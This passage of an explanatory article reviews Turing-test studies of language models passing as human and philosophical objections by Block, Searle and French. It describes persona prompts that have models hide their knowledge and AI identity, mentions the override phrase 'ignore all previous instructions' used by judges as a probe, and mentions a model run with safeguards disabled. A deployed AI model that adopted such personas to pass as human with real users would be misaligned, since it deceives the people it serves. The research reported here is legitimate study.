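GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, and the persona hardly affected it. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in the choice of words, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. The conversations therefore still contained traces of the machine, but human judges did not notice them or did not know what they meant. This does not undo the pass, because the Turing test asks whether *people* can tell the difference. It does mean that "indistinguishable from a human" is true only for a certain kind of judge. (GPTZero has a blind spot of its own. It caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, while the two language models caught it every time.)

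### What judges asked and why they chose the machine

Turing imagined judges asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. The judges in the five-minute experiments mostly made small talk, asking about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of rounds and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of rounds, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human.

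The most successful judges said something strange, such as a string of random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop the ones it was given. Few judges did either, so it isn't clear whether the tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, so a model trained on their writing can answer such questions convincingly.

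Questions about human experiences had seemed more useful in the 2024 study. Judges who asked them were right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for judges who asked about logic or maths. The newer models may have become better at talking about experiences, but the studies also differed in format, so the change is only suggestive evidence of this.

Judges most often based their choices on the witness's writing style, such as a typo or a phrase that sounded human, which made up 27% of the reasons they gave. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, and many judges just had a feeling. The most accurate reasons concerned how witnesses handled questions, such as always asking one back, and what they didn't know. One judge correctly identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something that "any AI should know". A model must therefore withhold much of its knowledge to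 pass.

Judges compare a witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. This helps explain how a machine can seem more human than a real person, since it only has to fit the judge's idea of a person better than the other witness does. It also explains some of ELIZA's wins. Several judges judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. By 2025 people expected a chatbot to be polite and helpful, so a primitive program that was neither could pass for an uncooperative person.

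Knowing more about AI did little to help judges identify it. In the 2023 public test, players who said they knew more about language models were slightly better at spotting them, and players improved with practice. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. These participants rated their own knowledge, however, and few of them are likely to have been experts.

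### GPT-5 and the 15-minute replication

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and did not let judges finish early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 rounds, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Both language models used the persona prompt.

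Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person in 89 of 150 rounds (59%), Llama 3.1 405B in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). The 95% intervals are about 51% to 67% for GPT-5 and 48% to 64% for Llama, so both models meet even the stricter rule here. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses.

The model changed along with the time limit, so the fall from 73% to 59% cannot be attributed to longer conversations alone. Llama allows a better comparison because it was given the same kind of prompt and faced Prolific judges in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still could not reliably pick out the person.

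### The Finnish test

All of these experiments were in English, the language with the most training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and predicted that it would fail. Less training text is available in Finnish, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

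The participants played in May 2026, and the results came out in September. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to the model, saw the two answers together and guessed which was human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges tested the model less thoroughly than that suggests. They were also answering another judge's questions, and the median judge asked only five.

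The researchers also took a new approach to the persona problem by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to write the prompt itself. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who uses incomplete sentences, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. It also advised against lists, textbook-like structure and constant friendly approval. When asked, the model could thus identify what it would take to seem human. The study didn't test the model without the persona, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped.

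The researchers added one instruction to the prompt, telling the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. This removed a clue, unrelated to the model's Finnish, that might have exposed it, but it also gave the model information that a human impostor would not have.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 counted as undecided because the judge had chosen the lowest confidence rating. The score adds 1 for each correct verdict, subtracts 1 for each wrong one and divides by the number of games:

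$$\frac{17-16}{36} \approx 0.03$$

A score of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and 0 is what guessing would produce on average. To find the uncertainty, treat each verdict as +1, −1 or 0. The average of the squared values is 33/36, which gives an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{1}{36} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{33/36-(1/36)^2}{36}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.31$$

or −0.28 to 0.34. If no verdicts were undecided, a score of −0.28 would mean that judges were right 36% of the time, and a score of 0.34 that they were right 67% of the time.

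This interval rules out the kind of failure seen with older models in three-party tests, where judges were right more than 90% of the time, equivalent to a score above 0.8. It can't establish that Finnish judges do no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the score did not differ significantly from 0. Under that rule, a model that judges correctly identify 60% of the time would still pass a 36-game test about three times in four. The result is good evidence that the model was hard to spot in Finnish, but much weaker evidence that it was as convincing as a Finn.

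In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Only 2 of those judgements were correct, while 15 were wrong and 6 undecided. In one exchange, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended exercising earlier and investing in Bitcoin at 18. The model told the child not to worry so much about other people's opinions, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, and the judge chose the model as the human.

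In similar games with human impostors, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders struggle to reproduce a group's way of speaking. The Finnish judges looked for the same clue, but the machine had mastered the local style. Questions based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models seemed to work better, with a score of 0.29, but judges used them in only 24 of the 178 exchanges.

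### Which models have taken the test?

GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5 have passed Jones and Bergen's three-party test with a persona prompt, and ChatGPT 5.2 has passed the smaller Finnish test. GPT-4o scored only 21% in the three-party test, but it had no persona prompt there. Jones and Bergen report that judges had taken it for a person 77% of the time in a two-party test with a persona. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with better instructions.

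No comparable three-party study of the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, seems to have appeared by early December. The largest recent project, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, October 2026), compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks and collected 72,191 judgements from people and AI judges. Conversation was only one of the tasks, alongside others such as writing image captions, associating words and estimating colours, so the total is not a count of Turing tests in the usual sense.

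Astra could probably pass a five-minute test with a suitable persona, since weaker models have done so, but greater ability does not automatically make a model seem more human. GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program about six decades older. Developers also train their models to be helpful and honest assistants, which is a different skill from pretending to be human. For now, anyone who applies the conversation-and-coding definition to Astra has to infer from older models' results whether it meets the conversation half.

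## Do models still pass when the test is harder?

Models have passed the Turing test by typing to strangers, usually for 5 to 15 minutes. Other researchers have made the test harder by having machines speak, imitate a particular person or join a group. Machines clearly failed only when they had to speak, and the speech systems tested date from 2025. The other results are harder to interpret because the samples were small or the judges only read finished conversations.

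### Speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. In a recording studio, 28 people from 10 countries and regions talked to nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

The judges in this test did not talk to anyone. They played an online game in which they heard a recording, in English or Chinese, and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. By mid-September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgements. The collection contained three kinds of dialogue:

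- **Human–machine** (669 dialogues): a volunteer talks to one of the nine systems.
- **Human–human** (673 dialogues): two people talk, either in a new recording or in one from an existing collection.
- **Pseudo-human** (144 dialogues): text-to-speech software reads out both parts of a script. Some scripts came from real conversations with slight changes, and GPT-4o wrote the others.

Players judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. For the nine systems, the rate ranged from 7% to 31%. The pseudo-human dialogues, in which software read from a script, were judged human less often than real people but more often than most of the systems. An artificial voice therefore explains only part of the systems' failure.

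The researchers had also given the systems a lot of help. They assigned some of them human roles, such as the volunteer's mother, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. They evened out the pauses so that slow replies couldn't identify a machine, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't imitate.

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues had people rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems came close to human scores for logical coherence and for remembering what was said, so they could mostly produce the sort of content that passes in a typed test. They fell short mostly in delivery. They spoke with a mechanically regular rhythm, stressed the wrong words and rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. If "ordinary conversation" includes a phone call, these systems did not meet the conversation half of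 the definition, though newer speech systems might.

### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge knows the person being imitated. A stranger only has to decide whether a witness seems human, but a friend also knows how that person writes and jokes. The judge chats with two participants for up to ten minutes. One is the person the judge knows, and the other is pretending to be that person.

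The researchers first had ten groups of three acquaintances play the game. The judges relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, so the researchers built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors in all three. It used a language model that could search ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then took part in two versions of the game.

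In 20 rounds the system played against the real author, and the judges correctly picked the author 13 times. In another 10 rounds the author was absent, and the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author. The judges picked the system in 7 of these.

Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out. The 95% Wilson interval, commonly used for small samples, for the system's true win rate is 18% to 57% against the author and 40% to 89% against a friend. The rounds against friends are still valuable because they compare the machine with a human impostor, as Turing's original game did.

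The rules also made the game easier for an impostor in one way, by giving each round a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers chose this format partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which a suspicious friend would naturally ask.

Wellyanto and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Language models failed to convince the acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Knowing the person seems to make a judge harder to fool, though nobody has measured by how much in a large live test.

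### Group conversations

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 people and 19 language models in group chats. Software randomly assigned them to rooms of four, where they talked for three minutes. Everyone in the room, including the models, then had to say which of the others were human.

No participant knew how many humans were in a room, so identifying one machine revealed nothing about the others. A participant who tossed a coin for each of the other three would get all three right one time in eight. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, and the researchers concluded that humans were still recognisable, but not reliably. The experiment had so few participants and such short chats that it is more useful as a trial of the format than as a measure of what the models can do.

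*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) had a larger sample, but its judges could not take part in the discussion. The researchers took real Reddit threads and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write an artificial thread of the same length and structure in reply to the same post. Participants saw the two threads side by side and chose the one they thought was human. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants.

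The participants chose the wrong thread 39% of the time (44% for Llama and 34% for GPT-4o). Bouleimen and colleagues note that the overall rate is above the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, but it is clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. If we treat the judgements as independent, its 95% interval is about 36% to 42%.

The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no characters to play, so better instructions might have helped. The most accurate participants said they had looked mainly at style. They noticed that the artificial threads lacked sarcasm and humour, or sounded too formal. Several also complained that the machine comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts. The researchers suspect that the machine comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

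### Conversation compared with other tasks

In their *Nature Human Behaviour* paper of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked whether machines can also pass as human outside conversation. They recruited 1,916 people as judges and also used 10 AI judges. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the 2025 preprint of the paper, give the human judges' results for each task:

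| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Writing image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Guessing would average 50%, so the judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. Some of these results reflect the judges' limitations more than the machines' abilities. For example, when the researchers placed recorded eye movements over the wrong image, judges still got only 50% right. People apparently can't read eye movements well enough for this task to be a demanding test of imitation.

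In the conversation task, the judges read chats of up to 24 messages. They judged chats to be human 64% of the time when both speakers were people and 57% of the time when both were AIs. When a person chatted with an AI, the judges rated the person human 68% of the time and the AI 44%. Seeing the two together apparently made the difference easier to notice. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, passed as human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, but 49% when it talked to a person.

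The researchers also ran a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a mobile app. The judges were right every time, but there were only ten conversations, according to Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, and that result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question because it was an AI, which revealed that it was not the person. The researchers then replaced it with Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards disabled, and ran 188 more trials with 28 people, in which the judges did make mistakes.

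These experiments suggest that people who only read a conversation are easier to fool than people who can ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans (2024)* supports this, since people who read transcripts of Turing tests were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations. Machines' good results in written group discussions may therefore overstate how well they would do in live ones.

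### Do more time and expertise help?

So far, there is only weak evidence that more time helps the judge. When Jones and Bergen extended their test from 5 to 15 minutes, Llama's win rate fell by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Longer Reddit threads were not consistently easier to identify either. Participants did best with threads of eight comments and were close to guessing with threads of 16, perhaps because they lost concentration.

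In the Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen, judges were undecided less often by the end of the games, but they were hardly more accurate. They were undecided in 24% of their 178 assessments during the games and in 8% of their final verdicts. Excluding undecided cases, they were right 49% of the time during the games and 52% at the end.

The strongest sign that length matters is Zhang and colleagues' live test of Llama, in which judges got better at spotting the model as the number of exchanges increased. But those conversations had no more than eight exchanges. We can't infer from any of these results how well a judge would do in two hours, which is long enough to ask for a detailed life story and check it for contradictions.

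The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI are better at recognising it. In the speech test, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Zhang and colleagues gave their three language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. In Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models had no consistent advantage.

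One possible explanation is that expertise helps when a machine has characteristic flaws, such as an unnatural speaking rhythm, and helps less when a persona prompt hides them. The studies also measured expertise differently, and Zhang and colleagues' experts only judged finished answers. Specialists who choose the questions themselves might do much better.

### Machines as judges

In October 2026, news sites reported that chatbots could rarely recognise one another. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots had identified three AI participants in 98 tests. The tests were part of *When machines judge humanness*, a study by researchers in Paris. The seven judges, which included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could each ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before deciding whether it was human.

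The study's abstract gives a total of 238 tests. The human participants were 20 members of the research group, according to Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, and the models also played the AI participants, using two different prompts. The numbers fit if each judge questioned all 20 people once and all seven models twice, once with each prompt:

$$7 \times 20 + 7 \times 7 \times 2 = 140 + 98 = 238$$

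Müller's percentages are also consistent with this. With a minimal prompt, which told the models to hide that they were AIs and write like people, the judges caught 3 out of 49 (6.1%). With a detailed prompt that asked for a consistent personality, short answers and occasional small mistakes, they caught none.

This seems to conflict with the *Inverse Turing Bench* results of Hager and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly picked the conversation between two people 78% of the time. One likely reason is that the benchmark's best judges were newer models. Older models did badly on it too: GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%. The prompts also matter, since even Opus 4.6 did much worse when the machine had a persona.

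The format also differed, because benchmark judges compared two transcripts and knew that exactly one had a human witness, while the Paris judges saw one participant at a time and could call everyone human. But a tendency to answer "human" can't fully explain the result, because the Paris judges gave the AI participants an average 88% probability of being human and the real people only 78%. They noticed some difference and misread it, as many human judges did with GPT-4.5.

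Their choice of questions may have contributed. They asked most often about feelings and memories, and human judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments had found questions about experiences among the least useful. The models on the benchmark read conversations that human judges had led, so they didn't have to think of any questions. No model served as a judge in both studies, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

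Good results from machine judges can also be misleading. Hager and colleagues warn that the best models they used as judges came out after the chatbots being judged, so their training data may have included text by those chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with a simple classifier trained on labelled messages. Given one message at a time, it recognised 67% of those written by machines, compared with 47% for people who read the whole conversation. BlenderBot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect but the hardest for people. But the classifier did slightly worse than people on chatbots that it hadn't been trained on. It had mostly learned the habits of particular chatbots, which would be of limited use against a new model.

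### What a two-hour test with experts would need

Nobody seems to have published a two-hour adversarial test with expert judges. The surveys of earlier Turing tests by Li and colleagues, Di Maio and colleagues, and Wellyanto and colleagues (November 2026) list none. Even in the long Finnish games, the judges were not AI specialists and asked few questions.

One obstacle is the time required. If a judge interviews one machine and one person for two hours each, a round takes four hours of the judge's time and two of the person's. Showing that an evenly matched machine's win rate is above 45% would take about 385 rounds, or 1,540 hours of expert interviewing. Showing only that the rate is above 40% would take about 97 rounds, or 388 hours.

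Both the judges and the human witnesses would need a reason to try hard. Wellyanto and colleagues offered their human groups $10 a round. The judge and the target shared the money if the judge was right, and the impostor received it if the judge was wrong. An expert test could pay the judge and the human witness in the same way. The organisers would also have to supervise the human witnesses to stop them asking a chatbot for help, and make the two witnesses' reply times and message lengths similar. In Zhang and colleagues' live test, reply times and message lengths remained possible clues after the researchers added delays and word limits.

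The machine should be a leading current model with a persona. The organisers could develop the persona with a separate group of judges, as Jones and Bergen did. It would need a life story detailed enough for two hours of questions.

A single overall result would not show whether extra time or expertise had helped the judges. To separate the two, the organisers could ask for provisional verdicts after 5, 15 and 60 minutes and run the same test with ordinary judges. If experts spotted the machine within five minutes and ordinary judges never did, expertise would explain the difference. If both groups started out guessing and improved over the two hours, the short tests would have given judges too little time.

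## Does passing as human show intelligence?

Philosophers have offered counterexamples to the claims that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence and that it is necessary. In this debate, "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write them as a particular character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine picks one of the conversations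 that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems to be a genius until people find out how he does it.

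Block thought that if engineers built general methods of learning and solving problems into a machine, the resulting intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not the parents. The lookup machine has a huge memory but no such methods, so in his view it only displays the intelligence of its makers.

The list would be impossibly long. Suppose that a conversation has only 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible strings of words is

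$$20{,}000^{100} = 2^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{430}$$

Most possible conversation strings are nonsense, but excluding those still leaves far more strings than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block considered an hour-long test of 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each sentence, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

He also suggested ways to shorten the list. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. The programmers could also store only one reply to each remark, so that the list only has to cover what the judge might say. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, these changes together reduce the list to 850⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁶, entries. Even with one atom per entry, the universe would run out of atoms after the judge had typed about 27 words.

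Block's machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, which was his answer to the obvious objection that nobody could ever build one. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. If the word meant that, an unintelligent machine with this capacity would be a contradiction, but Block had described such a machine without contradiction.

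The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested getting around this by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on how the machine works inside. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami defends the behavioural view, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

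Block's argument works against anyone who says that passing the test is all there is to intelligence. Adding a coding test doesn't help, since the programmers could also list a correct program for every request up to a certain length. The argument is much weaker against someone who treats a pass as *evidence* of intelligence, because we can rule out a lookup table in any real machine. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, consists of about 405 billion numbers. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 8 trillion possible three-word strings, about 20 times as many, so Llama can't be looking up whole conversations, though it may reuse phrases it has memorised.

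Block also described a more realistic machine, with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" to fill the gaps. It could make mistakes, because people in a long test also get bored, misread questions and ramble. It wouldn't need the full list of conversations, so the size of that list is no argument against it. To rule out that a system works this way, we need to know how it produces its replies, or to ask questions that such tricks can't handle.

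### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a program could give all the right answers without understanding anything. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside send in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and one question might be whether he ate it. Searle identifies the symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to work out which ones to send back.

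The rules are so good that Searle's answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program would have nothing that Searle doesn't have in the room, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand the story either.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

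A supporter of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the two are nothing alike, because the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

This answer is not decisive. It assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which is what the systems reply denies. Searle similarly complained that his opponents assumed the system must understand because it gives the right answers. A better Turing test couldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides already accept that the room would pass.

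Searle's argument is about understanding rather than ability, since it assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Searle also had no objection to what he called "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. If AGI means broad *ability*, a system could be an AGI even if Searle is right that it understands nothing.

Block's examples have more to do with ability, because a performance that depends on copying may fail when the task changes. The man who copies moves between two grandmasters would be helpless against only one. Block thought a large enough lookup table could in principle reproduce everything people do, and then only its inner workings would show that it wasn't intelligent. But in practice a table fails at whatever its makers left out.

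In 1950, Turing had already answered an objection like Searle's. The previous year, Professor Jefferson had said in a lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that another person thinks. Instead of constantly arguing about this, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

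Turing compared the test to an oral exam, which can show whether a student understands something or has merely learned it by heart. In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

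Follow-up questions like these are hard to prepare for, so good answers are evidence that a system is doing more than reciting memorised lines. But few judges asked them in the five-minute experiments that GPT-4.5 passed.

### How an intelligent machine could fail

Turing accepted that a machine might fail his test because it thought in its own way. Block similarly argued that if we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and published their papers in our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. A human judge in Turing's test might still identify them by their style.

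In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide that a machine certainly flies if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes does fly, but helicopters, jets and bats all fail. French thought that passing the Turing test would likewise be sufficient for intelligence, but that it tests for specifically human intelligence and so is of little use for finding any other kind.

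He argued that a judge could expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life by asking what he called *subcognitive* questions, which probe the unconscious associations people build up through experience. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have seen "dog". A judge could measure such differences in a group of people before the test, then give both witnesses the same task and see whose reaction times were closer to the group's average.

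French also proposed questions that don't require timing the answers. The judge might ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. "Flugblogs" sounds awful because it suggests words like "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" also suggests "ugly", but "snugly" and "cuddly" as well, so it's a rather sweet name for a bear. A machine can't look up the answers because the words are new. The judge can ask the same kind of question about familiar things, such as how good dry leaves are as a hiding place or how good a pen is as a weapon.

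French argues that banning such questions would not help, because nobody can separate them from ordinary ones. Judging a joke, a line of poetry or an analogy also depends on associations that come from experience. A person's body affects these associations too. People with eyes on their knees would think differently about long trousers and crowded hallways, and a judge could detect this in conversation.

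In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French repeated his prediction that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test. The following year the computer scientist Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could give humanlike answers to subcognitive questions by checking which words occurred together on 350 million web pages. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions, because it ignored context and how the words were related. He added that a clever judge could unmask a computer even if the program worked on many such questions.

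Language models also learn from text, but they get much closer to human judgements. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared their ratings of words with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the words as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship. For qualities such as emotion and how easily a word calls up a mental picture, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and bodily movement, it was 0.35 and 0.57. GPT-4 did better in each case, but both models did worse where having a body matters most, as one would expect from French's argument.

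More recent models have a different weakness. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts. The models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling, an upper benchmark based on people's answers, when rating how strongly a word relates to a quality such as emotion, but only 31.8% when saying freely what the same words meant to them. A judge might therefore learn more by asking what "freedom" brings to mind than by asking for French's ratings.

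French's scoring method may also favour the machine. His judge picks the witness whose answers are closer to the average of a group, but individual people differ from the average too. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might come closer to that average than any one person does.

French's prediction now looks doubtful, since models that have never tasted strawberries or fallen off a bicycle have passed 5- and 15-minute tests. He could fairly reply that those tests weren't rigorous, because the judges had not polled anyone in advance and most made small talk.

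A capable machine can fail much more simply, by saying that it is an AI. Developers usually train assistants to do this, so an assistant without other instructions fails as soon as the judge asks. This failure results from its design and is not evidence about its intelligence. Block's distinction between a *disposition* and a *capacity* applies here. A person who pretends to be stupid is not disposed to give clever answers but still has the capacity to. Similarly, an honest assistant may be able to talk like a person without being disposed to pass as one. Passing as human is therefore not necessary for intelligence, or for AGI.

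### Does the test measure intelligence or likeness to people?

Win rates don't measure intelligence, since the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without a comparable gain in intelligence. According to Jones and Bergen, the prompt even included instructions not to have expansive knowledge and to leave out full stops. Nor is GPT-4o less intelligent than ELIZA, although its win rate without a persona was slightly lower.

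Bergen told UC San Diego that the models had succeeded by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said of the test. Intelligence may have seemed the main obstacle to passing as human in 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation, but today a model can reveal that it is a machine by displaying more knowledge than a person would have.

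The organisers could ask judges a different question, such as whether each witness is as intelligent as an average person. Block considered and rejected this change because it circularly defines intelligence as whatever judges consider intelligent, and because judges might still mark a machine down for thinking in an unfamiliar way.

The strongest argument that passing as human does show intelligence is that keeping up a persona takes broad ability. A prompt can describe a shy 19-year-old, but it can't contain that person's answer to every question. The model has to work out what such a person would know about rent, football or a friend's wedding, and what they would find funny, while keeping track of what it has already said. GPT-4.5 had to do this during the conversation, whereas the programmers in Block's thought experiment did it in advance by imagining Aunt Bertha's replies. Jones and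 Bergen argue that this ability to adapt to a prompt is part of what makes language models so flexible.

Making the right mistakes can also take skill, although some, such as leaving out full stops, take almost no intelligence. The wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange, 105,621 instead of 105,721, is what someone would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds. A random wrong answer, such as 48,310, would look like a fault in the machine. Choosing a convincing error requires knowledge of both the right answer and how people tend to go wrong.

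Jones and Bergen accept that style matters but argue that machines "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone". In a three-party test, the machine has to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. That requirement is a good reason to doubt that typing in lower case would be enough, but it doesn't show how much else a machine needs when the human witnesses have no coaching and few judges ask difficult questions.

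Results from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, also leave open whether a persona can make up for a lack of ability. GPT-3.5 did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, which suggests that a persona can't, but it did nearly as well as GPT-4 in their 2024 test.

A persona is stronger evidence of broad ability when the judge tests it more thoroughly. Five minutes of small talk uses only a small part of what a 19-year-old knows and can do. In a two-hour test, a judge could ask the same character to explain a film plot, plan a cheap holiday, comfort a friend and learn the rules of a new game. A model that did all this without slipping would show a wide range of abilities, whatever style it typed in.

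### The ELIZA effect

People readily see a mind in very simple programs. Researchers call this the *ELIZA effect*, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. Block explains that ELIZA matched keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked by importance. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also swapped "you" and "me" to turn a statement into a question.

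If ELIZA found no keyword in a message, it could return to an earlier one. If a user had mentioned a boyfriend, for example, ELIZA might ask whether their latest remark had anything to do with him. Although the program was only about 200 lines long, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block took this as a warning about the Turing test. Whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are, and a more complex program with no intelligence might fool almost anyone. Gullibility matters most when a judge talks to only one witness, because a judge who readily attributes minds to things will accept any machine that chats fluently. In a three-party test, the same tendency also helps the real person, so the machine gains less from it.

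ELIZA's own results give a rough idea of how much careless judging matters. Suppose that some judges choose at random and the rest always recognise ELIZA. ELIZA then wins half of the random choices and nothing else. It won 18.3% of its rounds with undergraduate judges, so about 36.6% of their choices were random. Llama with a persona won 45.4% of its rounds with the same group. If *w* is its win rate among the judges who were paying attention, then

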